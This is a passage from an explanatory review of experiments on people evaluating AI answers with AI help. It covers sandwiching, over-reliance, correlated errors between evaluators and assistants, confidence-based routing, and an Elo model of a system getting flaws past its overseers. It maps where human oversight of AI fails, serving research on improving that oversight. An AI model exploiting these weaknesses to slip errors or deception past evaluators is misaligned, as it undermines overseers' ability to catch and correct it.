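In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching with the simplest kind of help, a chat with an unreliable language model. Participants answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and reading questions from QuALITY with a time limit. Participants who consulted the model did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone.

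In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation for the result on MMLU. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which we would not expect if questioning the model had exposed its mistakes. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern isn't proof. But some of the gain could have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

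Suppose people know the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest, so they score 47.5% on average. A model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions people know and on the ones they don't. People who answer what they know and copy the model on everything else score 30% + 0.7 × 65% = 75.5%. They beat the model by more than ten points without evaluating any of its answers. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy scores 96.5% and the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points.

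Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on QuALITY, where people and models may have had different skills to combine.

### Consulting the model about its own answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

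In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and then revised their answers. When the researchers asked the model directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, still significantly below the model's 75%.

Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. But their overall score of 71% implies that they gave the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they lost more right answers than they gained. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT‑3.5 had argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions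 would work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

Before the chat, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but they did not improve significantly more from their starting point. An exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong. Reading both sides made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

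The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they read an answer by GPT‑4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT‑4 to help people check its answer. The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than GPT‑4 alone.

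### Confirmation and deference

Both groups of freelancers became more confident in GPT‑4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could cause this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

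Even unbiased research can have this effect, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Suppose an answer makes five claims, four of them true, and the evaluator has time to check two at random. There is a 60% chance that both are true, which would reassure the evaluator. A list of points to check helps only if it leads the evaluator to the false claim. When GPT‑4's answer was wrong, experts thought that at least one point on its list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but that often fewer than half would.

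A participant who can't tell good answers from bad and knows that the model is right 75% of the time will score highest by always agreeing with it. But if evaluators always agree, a reward model can't learn from their ratings which answers are wrong.

### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g of 0.64), but somewhat worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23).

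| Experiments | Hedges' g against the better of person or AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, as only 34 comparisons involved them, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. Rating an AI system's answer is a decision, the kind of task where combining people and AI did worse.

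People who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to ignore advice. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

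Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this average obscures a difference between experiments. In most of the studies, people never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, explanations were associated with losses when people got no such feedback (−0.31) and with gains when they did (0.30).

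The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies with feedback may have caused the difference. If feedback helps, developers could mix problems with known answers into evaluators' work and tell them how they did. That would teach evaluators when to trust an assistant on those problems, but the assistant's reliability might differ on problems that nobody can check.

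### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has tested AI help on a rating task that developers need people to do, checking facts in a chatbot's answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and had careful raters establish whether each was accurate. Ordinary raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

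The researchers first combined people's verdicts with the AI's without letting people see the AI's work, a method they call hybridisation. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. If confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict, and otherwise they used the people's. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. These were 15% of all the sentences, so the 10.8-point improvement on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers picked the threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

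They then gave raters different parts of the AI's work to look at. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

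The full output helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, a pattern researchers call over-reliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 report, had warned that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Showing raters only quotations avoided the problem, presumably because they still had to interpret the evidence themselves. With quotations and a majority vote, people were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

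The benefit disappeared after raters had more practice. Working alone, they were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who tested the assistant once and kept using it could therefore have got worse ratings than with no assistant.

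### Errors that people and their assistants share

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for similar gains on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected judgements from 416 people and, for each question, used the most common answer among three raters. The human answers were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet's 65.3%, but the two were often wrong on different questions. On 12.7% of the questions, only the human answer was right, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

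The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
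| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. People misjudged about 10% of the detailed, unsafe plans without help, 19% with Sonnet's help and 15% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the help caused these differences, because of how they collected the ratings, though over-reliance would produce the same pattern.

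If the system being evaluated makes the same errors as the assistant, evaluators who copy the assistant will approve the answers they most need to reject. The harm to training is therefore greater than one would expect from the overall score.

The same problem can arise even if evaluators never let an assistant overrule them. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. An evaluator recognises all the right answers and catches ten of the wrong ones. An assistant is equally good, and the evaluator rejects an answer if either of them finds an error:

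| | Errors caught | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right | What the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 10 | 90 | 89% | 89% |
| Assistant whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's | 15 | 85 | 94% | 94% |
| Assistant that misses the same errors | 10 | 90 | 89% | 94% |

The assistant whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's catches half of the ten wrong answers the evaluator missed. The one that misses the same errors catches none, so accuracy doesn't change. But an evaluator who assumes the assistant's agreement is independent evidence becomes more confident, and can't notice the mistake from the ratings alone.

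Real assistants fall in between. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both parties fail on exactly the same questions. People and AI models scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, even though different companies made them. One AI model's agreement with another is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from an unaided person of similar accuracy. A person who has just read an AI model's opinion no longer provides the same independent check.

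### Deciding who judges which case

Sending each case to either a person or the AI, whichever is more likely to judge it correctly, keeps people's judgements independent. This worked for Jain and colleagues because low confidence reliably identified the sentences that people judged better than the AI did. Later experiments on a wider range of tasks were less successful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested hybridisation on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. It raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI model alone (GPT‑5‑mini) to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule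 for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of people or AI alone.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can be confidently wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the scores so that "80% confident" means right 80% of the time doesn't necessarily fix this, because the adjustment can leave the answers ranked in the same order. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would still accept the confident errors.

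### Dividing the judgement itself

Developers can divide the work within each case between people and AI, instead of dividing the cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These showed a small average gain that could easily have been due to chance.

It matters which smaller questions people are given. Xu and colleagues had GPT‑5‑mini split difficult questions into smaller ones and give people those it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 10 points on a set of factual questions and by 25 on QuALITY, but did not improve it on three tests of deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions in those tests were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. When Gemini split the questions in the experiment by Shi and colleagues,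 it often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what matters and AI looks for it in the answers. An expert reads a few answers and marks important points, for example, that the avocado trade in Mexico has attracted criminal groups. The expert also labels each point as essential, useful or something to avoid. An AI model may reword a point as a clear question, but may not add points of its own. The model then searches every answer for each point and shows the passages it found, so that the expert can correct a point that matches too much or too little.

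This order protects people's judgement because they form an opinion before they see the AI's. It also gives the AI a narrower job that people can check by reading a quotation. But it shares a weakness with rubrics, since the AI won't look for flaws that the expert didn't think of. An assistant that suggested missing points might catch such flaws, but it would also steer the expert. Dietz describes a prototype but doesn't report testing whether it makes evaluations more accurate.

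*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at the University of Michigan, gives some evidence for a similar arrangement. In the trial, 11 teaching assistants commented on the essays of 354 economics students. Instructors wrote detailed rubrics, and for each item GPT‑4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant chose to insert the draft or write something else.

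Students who received comments written with this help improved their essays more. Their revised drafts scored about five percentage points higher than those of students whose teaching assistants worked without AI, but the two groups did not differ on a later test of what they had learned. The teaching assistants saved no time. Writing comments is a creative task, so the gain fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

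The trial gives less evidence on whether the teaching assistants judged the essays more accurately. The researchers scored the drafts with an AI grader that used the same model and method that produced the suggestions. When they checked the grader against an expert on 60 essays, the two agreed on 84.6% of verdicts. The teaching assistants' final verdicts matched the AI's suggestions 88.7% of the time. The higher figure could mean that they accepted some suggestions they would have rejected if they had judged first, but the essays and markers were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. In interviews before the trial, experienced teaching assistants had asked to make their own judgement before reading the AI's.

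### When the system pulls further ahead

The experiments give some reason to expect AI help to become less effective as AI systems improve. People added least where the AI was already better than they were. If they answer the questions they know and copy the AI's answers to the rest, they add almost nothing to its accuracy once it gets nearly everything right. Researchers, including Engels and colleagues (2025), have started to study how oversight changes as models become more capable.

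Chess ratings offer a simple way to picture the problem. Treat oversight as a game in which the system wins if it gets a flaw past the evaluator, and give each side an Elo rating. The usual formula for the evaluator's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is the system's rating minus the evaluator's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, with a gap of 200 it is 24%, and with a gap of 400 it is 9%. An assistant that added 300 points to the evaluator's rating would raise that 9% to 36%. If the system then improved by another 300 points, the chance would be back at 9%, so help has to improve as fast as the system does.

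Real judgement differs from such a game in several ways. Players find out who won, which is how they get a rating, but an evaluator who approves a flawed answer may never learn that it was flawed. Many flaws are accidental errors rather than an opponent's deliberate moves. The gap also depends on the task, because some claims stay easy to check however capable the system is.

Sandwiching can measure how well AI help works only while experts still know the answers. Beyond that point, developers would have to assume that a method which helped non-experts judge today's models will also help experts judge stronger ones. Researchers can assess how plausible that assumption is by repeating the test with increasingly capable models and harder questions, and checking each time how many of the model's errors people catch.
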